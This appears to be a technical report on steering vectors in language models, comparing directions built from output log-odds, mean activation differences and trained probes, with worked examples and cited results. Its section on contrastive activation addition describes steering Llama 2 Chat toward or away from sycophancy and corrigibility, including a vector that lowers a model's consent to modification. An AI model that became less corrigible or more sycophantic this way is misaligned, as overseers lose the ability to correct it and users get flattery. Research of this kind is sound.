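# Defining steering directions by output probability ratios, by activation means or by probes

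## Activations, next-token probabilities and steering vectors

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's internal state while it generates text, in order to change some property of the text, such as its sentiment, language or verb tense. Unlike fine-tuning, steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the researcher can undo it by no longer adding the vector. Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, but it works through the input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) divides steering into three steps: choosing a concept, computing a vector that captures the concept's direction among the model's internal states, and adding that vector at chosen layers during generation.

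Researchers disagree about how to find a steering vector for a concept. Some average the model's activations over text with the concept and subtract the average over text without it. Some train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect the concept from activations, and use its weights as the vector. Others look for a vector that shifts the odds between paired output words such as "king" and "queen" while leaving other odds alone. Comparing these methods requires knowing how a model predicts its next word.

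### From a context to a probability for each word

The models in this report are transformers, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Braun (2026) describes the steps in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. A tokenizer splits the text into tokens and gives each an ID number; "cat" might become 1777. A lookup table turns each ID into a vector. A stack of layers then revises the vector at every position, mixing in information from other tokens, so "bank" can get a different vector near "river" than near "loan". The model uses a last matrix to convert the final vector into one score per vocabulary entry, then turns the scores into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

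An activation is the vector that a model holds for a token at a given layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as taking in the current activation, computing something from it and adding the result back, so that the activation at any depth is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream. A vector added from outside the model is one more term in the sum.

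Write x for the context and λ(x) for the final activation at the context's last token. (Most models rescale the vector just before the output, a step called layer normalisation; λ(x) here means the vector after that step.) Every vocabulary word y has an unembedding vector γ(y) of the same length. LLaMA-2-7B, a model that Meta released in 2023, has 32,000 such vectors of 4,096 numbers each, according to Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. Multiplying λ(x) and γ(y) entry by entry and adding up the products gives the dot product λ(x)·γ(y), which is the word's logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

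P(y | x) = exp(λ(x)·γ(y)) / Σ exp(λ(x)·γ(y′)), with the sum running over every word y′ in the vocabulary.

The denominator, or normaliser, makes the probabilities add up to one, so no word can gain probability unless others lose it.

"Word" is a slight simplification. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so there is no γ("princess") to work with.

### The log-odds of two words

Two candidate words in the same context share a normaliser, and dividing one probability by the other removes it:

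log [P(y₁ | x) / P(y₀ | x)] = λ(x)·γ(y₁) − λ(x)·γ(y₀) = λ(x)·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)).

The left-hand side is the log-odds of y₁ against y₀. At zero the two words are equally likely, and each unit increase multiplies the odds of y₁ by about 2.72. The log-odds equal the dot product of the final activation and a fixed difference of two unembedding vectors, so they do not depend on the other 31,998 words.

Suppose, for example, that activations had only two entries and the vocabulary only three words, with γ("king") = (1, 1), γ("queen") = (1, −1) and γ("team") = (0, 0). Let the context "Long live the" produce λ = (2, 0.5). The logits are then 2.5, 1.5 and 0. Their exponentials are 12.18, 4.48 and 1, which sum to 17.66, so "king" gets a probability of 0.690, "queen" 0.254 and "team" 0.057. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are 1.5 − 2.5 = −1. The shortcut gives the same answer without using "team",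 since γ("queen") − γ("king") = (0, −2) and (2, 0.5)·(0, −2) = −1.

### Adding a vector

Adding a vector v to the final activation λ with strength α gives λ + αv. This changes the log-odds of y₁ against y₀ by α v·(γ(y₁) − γ(y₀)). The change doesn't depend on the context, so adding the same vector to the final activation at the same strength shifts a given pair's log-odds by the same amount after every prompt. In the toy model, v = (0, −1) adds 2 to the log-odds of "queen" against "king" per unit of strength.

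| Strength α | Log-odds, "queen" against "king" | P("king") | P("queen") | P("team") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.690 | 0.254 | 0.057 |
| 1 | +1 | 0.254 | 0.690 | 0.057 |
| 2 | +3 | 0.046 | 0.926 | 0.028 |

In the last column, the probability of "team" halves at strength 2 even though its logit is 0 in every row, because the logit of "queen" has grown and made the normaliser larger. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) make the general point that a vector can hold some logit differences constant while the probabilities change considerably.

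In practice researchers usually add the vector earlier, at one of the middle layers. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, write the common form as h′ = h + αv, where h is the activation at the chosen layer. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave an influential early demonstration in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*. They ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, multiplied the difference by a strength coefficient and added it at a chosen layer while the model processed a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

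Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, with a vector for the topic of weddings, and found that the effect depended on the layer. It was present at the first layer, grew until layer 6 and then declined. At layer 6, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without steering.

The exact formula for the log-odds no longer applies when a vector is added early, because the remaining layers are nonlinear and process the altered activation before it reaches the softmax. Shafran and Geva approximate the result for small changes with a matrix of sensitivities, which records how much each logit responds to a small change in each entry of h and depends on the context. Across four model families and 50 concepts, they found that the same direction could promote its concept after one prompt, do almost nothing after another and sometimes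 suppress it.

### Counterfactual pairs and two kinds of ratio

So far v has been an arbitrary vector. To call it a vector *for gender*, we need to say what it would mean to change gender and nothing else. Park, Choe and Veitch define a concept as any factor of variation that can be changed in isolation. They mostly consider concepts with two values, which they put in order so that the sign of a direction is meaningful. The vector for male ⇒ female points the opposite way from the vector for female ⇒ male.

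A counterfactual pair is two words or two prompts that differ only in the concept. "King" and "queen" are one example, and the prompts "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," are another. Subtraction gives a difference of unembedding vectors, γ(y₁) − γ(y₀), for a pair of words, which are model outputs, and a difference of activations, λ(x₁) − λ(x₀), for a pair of prompts, which are inputs.

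Each side comes with its own ratio of probabilities, and the two are easy to confuse. The ratio between two words in one context, P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x), is the one from the derivation above, where the normaliser cancels. The ratio of one concept's probability between two prompts, P(female | x₁) / P(female | x₀), compares different contexts, and different contexts have different normalisers. If the single word "queen" stands in for everything female, the softmax gives

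log [P("queen" | x₁) / P("queen" | x₀)] = (λ(x₁) − λ(x₀))·γ("queen") − (A(x₁) − A(x₀)),

where A is the logarithm of the normaliser. The last bracket does not vanish, and it depends on the whole vocabulary.

The table shows how much the two ratios can differ. If its first and last rows are the outputs of two different prompts, the log-odds of "queen" against "king" rise by 4, from −1 to +3. The probability of "queen" rises from 0.254 to 0.926, and the logarithm of the ratio between those probabilities is only 1.29, because the dot product contributes 2 and the larger normaliser subtracts 0.71. Park, Choe and Veitch use both ratios in the same paper. The ratio between words appears in a theorem about predicting a concept from an activation, and the ratio between prompts appears in their definition of a direction for changing the concept.

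### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, we would expect that one fixed vector could turn male words into female ones across many contexts, though the softmax does not guarantee it.

It grew out of work on word vectors, a precursor of activations in which a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. In *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), Tomas Mikolov's group described what has become the standard example, in which subtracting the vector for "Man" from the vector for "King" and adding the vector for "Woman" gives a result closest to the vector for "Queen". Such analogies held only some of the time. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note that GloVe, a widely used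 set of word vectors, scored 75% on early analogy tests but under 30% on a larger and more varied one.

For present-day models, the hypothesis has a strong and a weak version. The strong version says that all or nearly all features are directions, which Braun judges almost certainly false for transformers. Some models, for instance, represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which no single direction can describe. The weak version says that some features are directions, and plenty of evidence supports it, for features such as sentiment, gender and the release dates of books. Lee and colleagues object that the weak version is close to unfalsifiable, because its defenders can dismiss any counterexample as a feature the claim didn't cover. They want anyone making such a claim to specify the model, the place in the model, the feature and the data.

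Their own example shows why the list has to include the feature. In a GPT model trained only on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white ones in the activations with 62 to 75% accuracy. Accuracy reached 99% when researchers described the stones on the same board as "my stone" and "your stone" instead.

The mathematics of log-odds applies to the final activation, but experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure, and the most effective steering, around the middle of the network. Nobody has explained this mismatch, which Lee and colleagues list as an open problem.

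Ostermann and colleagues hold that steering needs only approximate linear structure, stable enough for an added vector to have a predictable effect. That seems the right standard for a practical method, but it does not determine which vector to add.

### Reading a concept and changing it

"Linear" can mean several things. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that the middle layers represent features linearly from the claim that a linear operation can recover them. For steering, the most important distinction is between reading directions and steering directions. The dot product of a reading direction with an activation predicts the value of a concept. Adding a steering direction to an activation changes the concept in the output.

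Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that steering vectors and reading vectors are different kinds of mathematical object, even though a computer stores both as lists of numbers. Suppose an engineer made the first entry of every activation in a model ten times larger and adjusted the later weights so that the outputs stayed the same. A steering vector would then need its first entry multiplied by ten to have the same effect, while a reading vector would need its first entry divided by ten to give the same prediction. If the two vectors were identical before the change, they would differ after it, even though the model's behavior had not changed.

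Experiments also show that the easiest vector to read is not always the best one for steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conflicting instructions, such as a request for JSON against a request for plain text. Adding the vector that was easiest to read caused refusals and repetition, and it scored only 0.156 on the study's measure of successful steering. The highest score in the experiments was 0.530.

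A direction can therefore fit a concept well by one criterion and poorly by another. We could define the direction of a concept as the one that points from the average activation without the concept to the average with it, the one that best predicts the concept, or the one that, when added, changes the right probability ratios and leaves the rest unchanged.

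## Directions from differences of mean activations

The mean difference is the average activation with a concept minus the average without it. Computing it requires no training, only running the model on prompts of both kinds. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue that it is the best single vector for turning activations without a concept into activations with it. Their proof is short and correct, but the significance of the result depends heavily on the definition of "best".

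### Contrastive activation addition

Turner and colleagues built their love-against-hate vector from one pair of prompts, but the prompts in any one pair differ in more than the intended concept. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues used hundreds of pairs to steer the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat on behaviors such as sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user thinks) and corrigibility (accepting correction and modification by people). The method has five steps.

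1. Collect pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but they end in different answer letters. One corrigibility question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang. The positive prompt ends with the letter for "Yes, I consent to this change", the negative prompt with the letter for refusing consent.
2. Run the model on both prompts and record the activation at the answer letter, giving hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ for pair i.
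3. Subtract within each pair and average over all N pairs: m = (1/N) Σ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻).
4. Repeat this at every layer, add each vector with strengths 1 and −1 on questions held out from step 1, and keep the layer with the largest effect. This was layer 13 in the smaller model and usually 14 or 15 in the larger one.
5. Add αm at every token after the user's prompt. Large values of α make the text worse, so the strength has to be a compromise.

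Panickssery and colleagues looked for corrigibility in the activation at the answer letter. When they let the model continue after the letter, it usually went on to justify the answer, which suggests that the activation there reflects more than a choice between A and B. In early layers, the activations separated only by letter. About a third of the way through the network, they began to separate by behavior as well, sometimes abruptly from one layer to the next.

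The choice of layer is less certain than it looks. Activations have larger norms in later layers, but the sweep used the same multiplier at every layer, so a layer could have performed worse because it needed a different multiplier. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge this.

On 50 held-out corrigibility questions, the 13-billion-parameter model gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering, 0.83 with the vector added and 0.45 with it subtracted. Steering changed the probability of the sycophantic answer only slightly, from 0.63 without steering to 0.60 with the vector added and 0.56 with it subtracted. The vectors came from multiple-choice questions but also affected free-form answers. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, the smaller model called it a great idea with the sycophancy vector added at strength 2, and advised against it at strength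 −2.

### What cancels in the average

The case for matched pairs is that everything the two prompts share drops out of the subtraction. To see exactly when this works, suppose that an activation is a sum of contributions from separate features. Let v be the contribution of the target concept and uⱼ the contribution of one unit of some other feature j. Then

m = v + Σⱼ Δⱼuⱼ,

where Δⱼ is the average amount of feature j in the positive prompts minus the average amount in the negative prompts. Feature j cancels if and only if Δⱼ is zero, assuming that the uⱼ don't happen to offset one another.

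The topic of a question is the same on both sides of every pair, so it cancels exactly, even with a single pair. The answer letter is different on the two sides of every pair and can only cancel across pairs. Let u be the effect of ending in A rather than B, and let p be the share of questions in which A is the desired answer. Those questions contribute v + u and the others v − u, so

m = v + (2p − 1)u.

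The answer letter's contribution cancels out of the vector when p = 0.5. If p = 0.7, the vector contains 0.4u, and adding it would push the model towards answering A whatever the question.

Averaging the differences gives the same vector as subtracting the two averages, so changing which negative prompt is paired with which positive prompt doesn't change m. Pairing helps when researchers write the dataset, because it forces the two sides to contain the same topics in the same proportions.

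More data doesn't remove a feature that correlates with the concept across the whole dataset. If the positive reviews in a sentiment dataset are longer than the negative ones, the vector will include length no matter how many reviews there are. Unmatched prompts can introduce many such features at once.

The assumption that features combine by addition can also fail. Changing "he" to "she" might shift the activation one way in a sentence about monarchs and another way in a sentence about nurses. The mean difference is then the average of these shifts over whichever sentences the researcher collected, and it may not be the right shift for any of them.

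### Why the mean should approach the right direction

Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, give a geometric reason to expect that a mean over diverse pairs will work. Their example is truthfulness. In the simplest case, a vector a measures the concept: a·h equals b₀ for false statements and b₁ for true ones. Many vectors would move an activation from b₀ to b₁. The shortest is

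η = (b₁ − b₀)a / ‖a‖²,

where ‖a‖ is the length of a. Adding η leaves unchanged every concept whose direction is at right angles to a, which makes it the ideal steering vector in this picture.

Researchers don't know a in advance, but they have a set of counterfactual pairs, each with a true and a false answer to the same question. The difference for pair i is η + rᵢ, where rᵢ is at right angles to a. Rajendran and colleagues assume that the two answers agree on every other concept relevant to their own question. Two answers about geography may still differ in a way that would matter only in another context, such as a conversation about cooking. A single difference is therefore a poor steering vector. But if the questions are varied enough, the vectors rᵢ should point in unrelated directions, so their average should be close to zero and the average difference close to η.

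This is a heuristic, and Rajendran and colleagues explicitly make no formal claim for it. It requires the leftovers to average to zero, which variety alone doesn't guarantee. If true answers tend to be more cautious in tone than false ones, each rᵢ includes some caution, and so does the mean.

Every pair's difference contains the full η, so any weighted average of the differences does too, provided that the weights add up to one. Rajendran and colleagues used this to give more weight to pairs whose questions resembled the one the model was answering. They tested this weighting on LLaMA-7B with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

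| Vector | Accuracy | Change in next-token probabilities (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.7% | 0 |
| Probe weights | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Mean difference | 28.8% | 0.27 |
| Weighted by similarity | 29.5% | 0.41 |

The mean difference beat the probe by 1.8 percentage points, but it also changed the model's predictions more than four times as much, as measured by KL divergence (how far one probability distribution is from another). The table therefore doesn't show which would do better if both changed the predictions equally.

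### The optimality theorem

Im and Li prove their result without assuming that features add up or that the prompts are well matched. They ask for the vector v that brings negative activations closest to their positive partners, as measured by the average squared distance E‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². Writing d for the difference h⁺ − h⁻, we can split this into two parts:

E‖d − v‖² = E‖d − m‖² + ‖m − v‖².

Only the last term depends on v, and it is zero when v = m, so the mean difference is optimal. If every pair differs by the same vector, E‖d − m‖² is also zero, and adding m turns each negative activation into its positive partner.

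The theorem also still holds when the units change, because m rescales with the activations. Yao, Li and Liu require this of a steering vector.

The theorem is general enough to hold even when the differences point in very different directions, in which case m is the best constant shift but still a poor one. Also, m minimises a distance between activations. Because the later layers are nonlinear, the vector that brings activations closest to their targets may not be the one that changes the output probabilities in the desired way.

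The theorem also assumes that the activation we steer starts on the negative side. Im and Li tested cases where it doesn't, using questions on which a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model already favored the target answer. Adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer by 7 to 53 percentage points for all seven behaviors they tested, while steering with a probe's weights raised it for all seven.

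Over all questions, the mean difference still outperformed the probe and two vectors based on principal component analysis (PCA) on every behavior in the multiple-choice tests. PCA finds the direction along which data vary most. For corrigibility, the average probability of the target answer was 86% with the mean difference, 79% with the probe and 64% with either PCA vector. When GPT-4 rated free-form answers, the mean difference did best on four behaviors and the probe on three.

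Neither comparison was entirely fair. Im and Li chose the layer from a sweep that used the mean difference, which may have favored that method. In the free-form test, they fixed the strength at 1 and −1 even though the vectors had different lengths, so the probe's three wins may be partly due to its vector's length.

### Normalising each difference

A plain average weights long differences more heavily than short ones. For example, the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10) sum to (2, 10), which points 79 degrees away from the direction of the first two. If we first scale each difference to length one, the sum is (2, 1) and the angle falls to 27 degrees.

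Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, turn this scaling into a statistical method, which they call SAND (Sum of Activation-based Normalised Differences). They treat the scaled differences d̂ᵢ = dᵢ/‖dᵢ‖ as random draws from a von Mises–Fisher distribution, roughly a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. Its density is c(κ) exp(κ μ·d̂), where μ is the central direction, κ sets how tightly the draws cluster around it, and c(κ) makes the total probability one. The log-likelihood of N draws is

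N log c(κ) + κ μ·Σd̂ᵢ.

For any positive κ, this is largest when μ points along Σd̂ᵢ, so the estimated concept direction is the sum of the scaled differences. The distribution has a single peak, so if the differences form two separate clusters, the estimate can fall between them.

A variant of SAND measures the length of an activation difference d as √(dᵀCov(γ)d) instead of ‖d‖, where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. For a difference between final activations, this length is the standard deviation, across the vocabulary, of the logit changes that adding d would cause. The variant therefore scales each difference by its effect on the output. In the Llama 2 chat models, the two versions gave very similar directions because the unembedding vectors vary by comparable amounts in most directions.

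Nguyen and Leng also use SAND to argue for defining directions by activation differences rather than by pairs of output words. Truthfulness has no word pair like "king" and "queen", because no single word makes "The earth is flat" untrue. A method based on activations needs only true and false passages, which can be of any length. They add that word pairs are ambiguous, since "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter and rank in a pack of cards.

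The point about truthfulness seems to me a real advantage; the point about ambiguity is weaker.

"King" and "queen" are also ambiguous as prompts, because they differ in card rank as well as gender. Nguyen and Leng built their own gender vector from prompts of a single word and a space. Using many pairs solves the problem, since pairs such as "uncle" and "aunt" differ in gender but not in card rank. A method based on output words can also use many pairs.

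They tested that gender vector at the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B, on 15 prompts for which "king" was the most likely next word. As expected, the vector raised the odds of "queen" against "king", and a French-to-Spanish vector had little effect on those odds. A PCA vector for gender incorrectly lowered them.

These experiments compare SAND's performance with PCA, though, not with the plain mean difference, and SAND's directions turned out close to that difference. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026) test against the plain mean difference in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, using a "unit mean" that is SAND with ordinary lengths. On Gemma 3 27B, the unit mean steered better for 12 of 20 concepts and never scored more than one point lower on a 100-point scale. The largest gain, 6.5 points, came on a concept for which a few differences were about ten times as long as the rest. The lengths varied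 less on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Robertson and colleagues recommend the plain mean difference there.

### The end of the prompt or the whole response

Contrastive activation addition uses one activation per prompt, taken at the last token. Later work often lets the model write a response and averages the activations over the response's tokens. Robertson and colleagues compared the two methods, following a procedure that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025 for character traits. For each concept, GPT-5 wrote five pairs of opposing instructions and 100 questions. The model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 500 differences per layer.

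Vectors averaged over responses steered better. This is a little surprising given the cancellation argument, because two full responses differ in wording, length and much else, while the prompts in contrastive activation addition differ by one letter. A plausible explanation is that the response average captures the concept as the model expresses it, in the same kind of position where steering later adds the vector.

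Activations at the end of the prompt were more useful for choosing a layer. Robertson and colleagues measured how similar the 500 differences were in direction at each layer, then searched for the best layer and strength among only the 15 layers with the most similar differences. This cut the average number of trials needed to come within 5% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2 and barely changed the best score. Restricting the search noticeably hurt steering in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by almost 11 points in the worst case.

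In the same data, the differences were far from the constant shift of the ideal case. On average, the question accounted for 42% of the variation in direction, the wording of the instructions for 16%, and the interaction between the two for the remaining 42%. Robertson and colleagues tried to improve the mean for eight concepts on Gemma 3 27B by giving less weight to inconsistent instructions. The new vectors were almost parallel to the old ones, and steering improved by 0.1 points. Dropping the least consistent instruction pair made steering 0.7 points worse.

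## Directions from trained probes

A probe predicts a concept from an activation h by computing w·h + b, where w holds one weight for each entry of h and b is a constant. To steer, researchers add w to the activation. In Im and Li's tests, this usually worked worse than adding the mean difference. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) identifies one reason why a probe can predict well but steer badly, and shows that a penalty on the weights can help.

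### Fitting a probe

For a concept with two values, the usual method is logistic regression. Label each of n activations yᵢ = 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent, then choose w and b to minimise

(1/n) Σ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·hᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The logarithm is small when w·hᵢ + b has the right sign and is far from zero. The remaining term is the ridge penalty, which keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the loss may have no minimum. If some w and b separate the two classes perfectly, doubling both always reduces the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Perfect separation is easy when activations have thousands of entries and there are only hundreds of prompts.

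For a concept with a numerical value fᵢ, such as a year, least squares minimises Σ (w·hᵢ + b − fᵢ)². Ridge regression minimises the same sum plus λ‖w‖².

The main argument for probes is that, unlike the mean difference, they take into account how the entries of an activation vary together. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives a minimal example from brain recording. One sensor picks up a signal of interest plus the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and another picks up only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. The best weights are (1, −1), because x₁ − x₂ is exactly s. The mean difference between recordings with and without the signal points along (1, 0), so using it as the weights leaves the heartbeat in the prediction. If both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no classifier can be more accurate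 than a linear one that corrects for noise in this way.

In language models, probes also classify concepts more accurately than mean differences computed from the same labels. In *RAPTOR*, Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained logistic probes with a ridge penalty on six models and six datasets, covering concepts such as sarcasm and hate speech. At the best layer, the probes averaged 86.6% accuracy on test data, compared with 82.7% for a classifier based on the mean difference. Averaged over all layers, the gap was about 7 percentage points.

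Researchers can also check a direction's accuracy on held-out prompts before they steer with it. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, provide some evidence that this check is useful. They looked for a direction for capitulation, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. They computed each direction as a difference of means but scored it like a probe, by how well it separated held-out examples, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the direction scored 0.778, and removing it from the activations cut the rate of switching to a wrong answer by 4.8 percentage points, or about a quarter. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the direction scored 0.710, barely above their preset threshold of 0.70, and removing it had no detectable effect. Removing a direction that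 had failed the threshold in a smaller Qwen model also had no detectable effect. The pattern is encouraging, though three models are too few to establish a rule.

A probe can fit perfectly at every layer, in which case its fit doesn't help in choosing one. This happened in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026), where a ridge probe predicted the size of a number from 4,096 activation entries and the data contained only 26 distinct sizes.

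### Why good weights for prediction can be bad for steering

Steering with the weights from the heartbeat example means adding (1, −1), which turns (s + d, d) into (s + d + 1, d − 1). The sensors would show the same values if the signal had risen by 2 and the heartbeat had fallen by 1. The weight of −1 helped prediction by subtracting the heartbeat, but in steering it changes the heartbeat. The vector that changes only the signal is the mean difference, (1, 0).

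Haufe and colleagues warned neuroscientists, in a paper that wasn't about steering, not to treat a classifier's weights as a map of the brain, since a surgeon who relied on such a map might cut the wrong tissue. In another of their examples, two classes have their centres at (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), so only the first channel differs between them on average. But the noise in the two channels is correlated, so the best classifier has weights proportional to (1, 2), with the larger weight on the second channel, whose average is the same for both classes.

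They also give a correction. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the pattern that corresponds to a probe with weights w is

a = Σw / Var(w·h).

The pattern is the average change in the activations when the probe's output rises by one. A least-squares probe has weights w = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations and c is the covariance of each activation entry with the target, so Σw = c. When the target is 1 for activations with the concept and 0 for the rest, c is the mean difference multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the share of activations with the concept. Correcting a least-squares probe for a two-valued concept therefore gives a multiple of the mean difference, which can be computed without training a probe.

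Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, measured how much the correction matters in language models. They fitted 150 logistic probes to activations from step-by-step reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Each probe predicted whether copying an activation into a run without reasoning would lead to the correct answer. The corrected patterns were almost parallel to the mean differences, with a median cosine similarity of 0.99 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The raw weights were much less similar to the patterns, with cosine similarities of 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen. The weights also changed more than the patterns when Mehrafarin and Konstas refitted the probes on different subsets of the questions.

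Noise isn't the only reason for the two to differ. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* considers activations that are exact sums of feature contributions. There, a probe works if its weights are nearly at right angles to the contributions of all the other features. They don't have to resemble the contribution of the feature that the probe predicts. (Yao, Li and Liu's argument about units leads to the same separation.)

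A regression can also overestimate the effect of steering. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) studied directions from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions out of many thousands. They fitted a linear regression of an answer's log-probability on each direction's strength across ordinary prompts, then steered slightly along the direction and measured the effect. For the directions with the largest regression coefficients, the typical coefficient was more than 100 times the measured effect. They also prove that when ordinary activations never vary along a direction, no amount of data from those activations can determine the effect of steering along it.

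### The weight on each component

Emneby and colleagues concentrate on directions along which activations do vary, but only a little. Their analysis describes activations by their principal components, which are axes chosen so that the coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Let zⱼ be the coordinate of activation j along one component and fⱼ the value of the concept, both shifted to have mean zero. Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, ridge regression splits into a separate problem for each component, which is to minimise

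Σ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

w = Σ zⱼfⱼ / (Σ zⱼ² + λ) = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance of the component with the concept in the sample. Setting λ to zero gives the least-squares weight.

Even if a component is unrelated to the concept, their covariance in a finite sample will not be exactly zero. It will typically be around σσ_f/√n, where σ is the component's standard deviation, σ_f is the concept's and n is the sample size. Least squares divides this by σ², so the weight is about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ approaches zero. Ridge regression with penalty λ divides by σ² + λ/n instead, so the weight is at most about σσ_f√n/λ, which shrinks as σ does.

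For an illustration, take 8,000 activations, a concept with standard deviation 1, and λ = 10,000.

| Component | Standard deviation | Covariance | Least-squares weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 2 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Quiet and unrelated | 0.001 | 0.000011 | 11.2 | 0.000009 |

The least-squares weight of 11.2 on the quiet component does little harm to the predictions because it multiplies a coordinate of about 0.001. It typically shifts them by about 0.01, compared with 0.3 from the informative component. But a steering vector with the same weights points almost entirely along the quiet component.

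### Birth years in Llama-2-7B

Emneby and colleagues tested this with birth years, for which earlier researchers had already found a direction that changed a model's answers. They gave Llama-2-7B 8,000 prompts of the form "{name} was born in 19" about people born between 1900 and 1999. They then fitted probes to the activation at the last token of the name in layer 8, where interventions had worked best. They scored the output by its expected decade, which is the average of the ten possible next digits weighted by the model's probabilities.

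Their intervention was a swap between two people. Suppose that the base prompt is about someone born in the 1920s and the source prompt about someone born in the 1980s. For a direction v of length one, they changed the base activation to

h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v,

which replaces the base's coordinate along v with the source's and leaves everything at right angles to v alone. If v is the direction that the model uses for birth year, the expected decade should move from around 2 towards 8. The intervention loss is the average squared distance between the expected decade after the swap and the source's true decade.

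For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS) to train a single direction on the intervention loss itself. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) describes the general form of DAS, which learns a rotation of activation space such that swapping a few of the rotated coordinates between two prompts has the intended effect on the output.

| Direction | Prediction loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
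|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The least-squares probe gave the best predictions on these prompts, but its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. The ridge probe roughly halved the loss and came close to DAS. DAS should do well on this loss because it minimises it directly. The 26.3° angle between the ridge and DAS directions is more informative, because two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to 90° apart, and the ridge weights came from predicting birth years, with intervention results used only to pick λ.

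Most of the components looked like noise. When Emneby and colleagues tested them by splitting the prompts in half, 3,976 of the 4,096 had a covariance with birth year within three standard errors of zero. They also ran DAS within the span of the 100 components with the largest least-squares weights, to check whether several inert components formed an effective direction together. They found no such direction, but those 100 components accounted for only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight. The ridge probe largely ignored the component with the most variance, about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction, so ridge regression was not simply picking that component.

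An ordinary check on held-out prompts would have shown that the least-squares probe was overfitting. With 4,096 weights and only 8,000 prompts, it could easily fit noise. When Emneby and colleagues trained it on 80% of the prompts, its loss was 0.05 on those and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's loss was nearly the same on both, at 0.27 and 0.28.

### A probe that generalised and still did nothing

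The other experiment, on a small transformer that predicts the output of a hidden Markov model, showed no such warning sign on held-out prompts. A hidden Markov model is a random process that moves between hidden states (three in this experiment) and emits a symbol at each step. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. Those three probabilities exactly determine the correct next-symbol probabilities, so the correct output is known for every intervention.

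Emneby and colleagues fitted probes for the three probabilities on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so there was no sampling noise. They then moved activations by the smallest amount that would change the probe's prediction to a chosen target. Steering with the least-squares probe had almost no effect on the output, and its intervention loss was 0.214, compared with 0.00195 for ridge and 0.00188 for DAS. Yet when they held out some sequences, the least-squares probe predicted the unseen ones with about a tenth of the ridge probe's loss (0.00043 against 0.0049).

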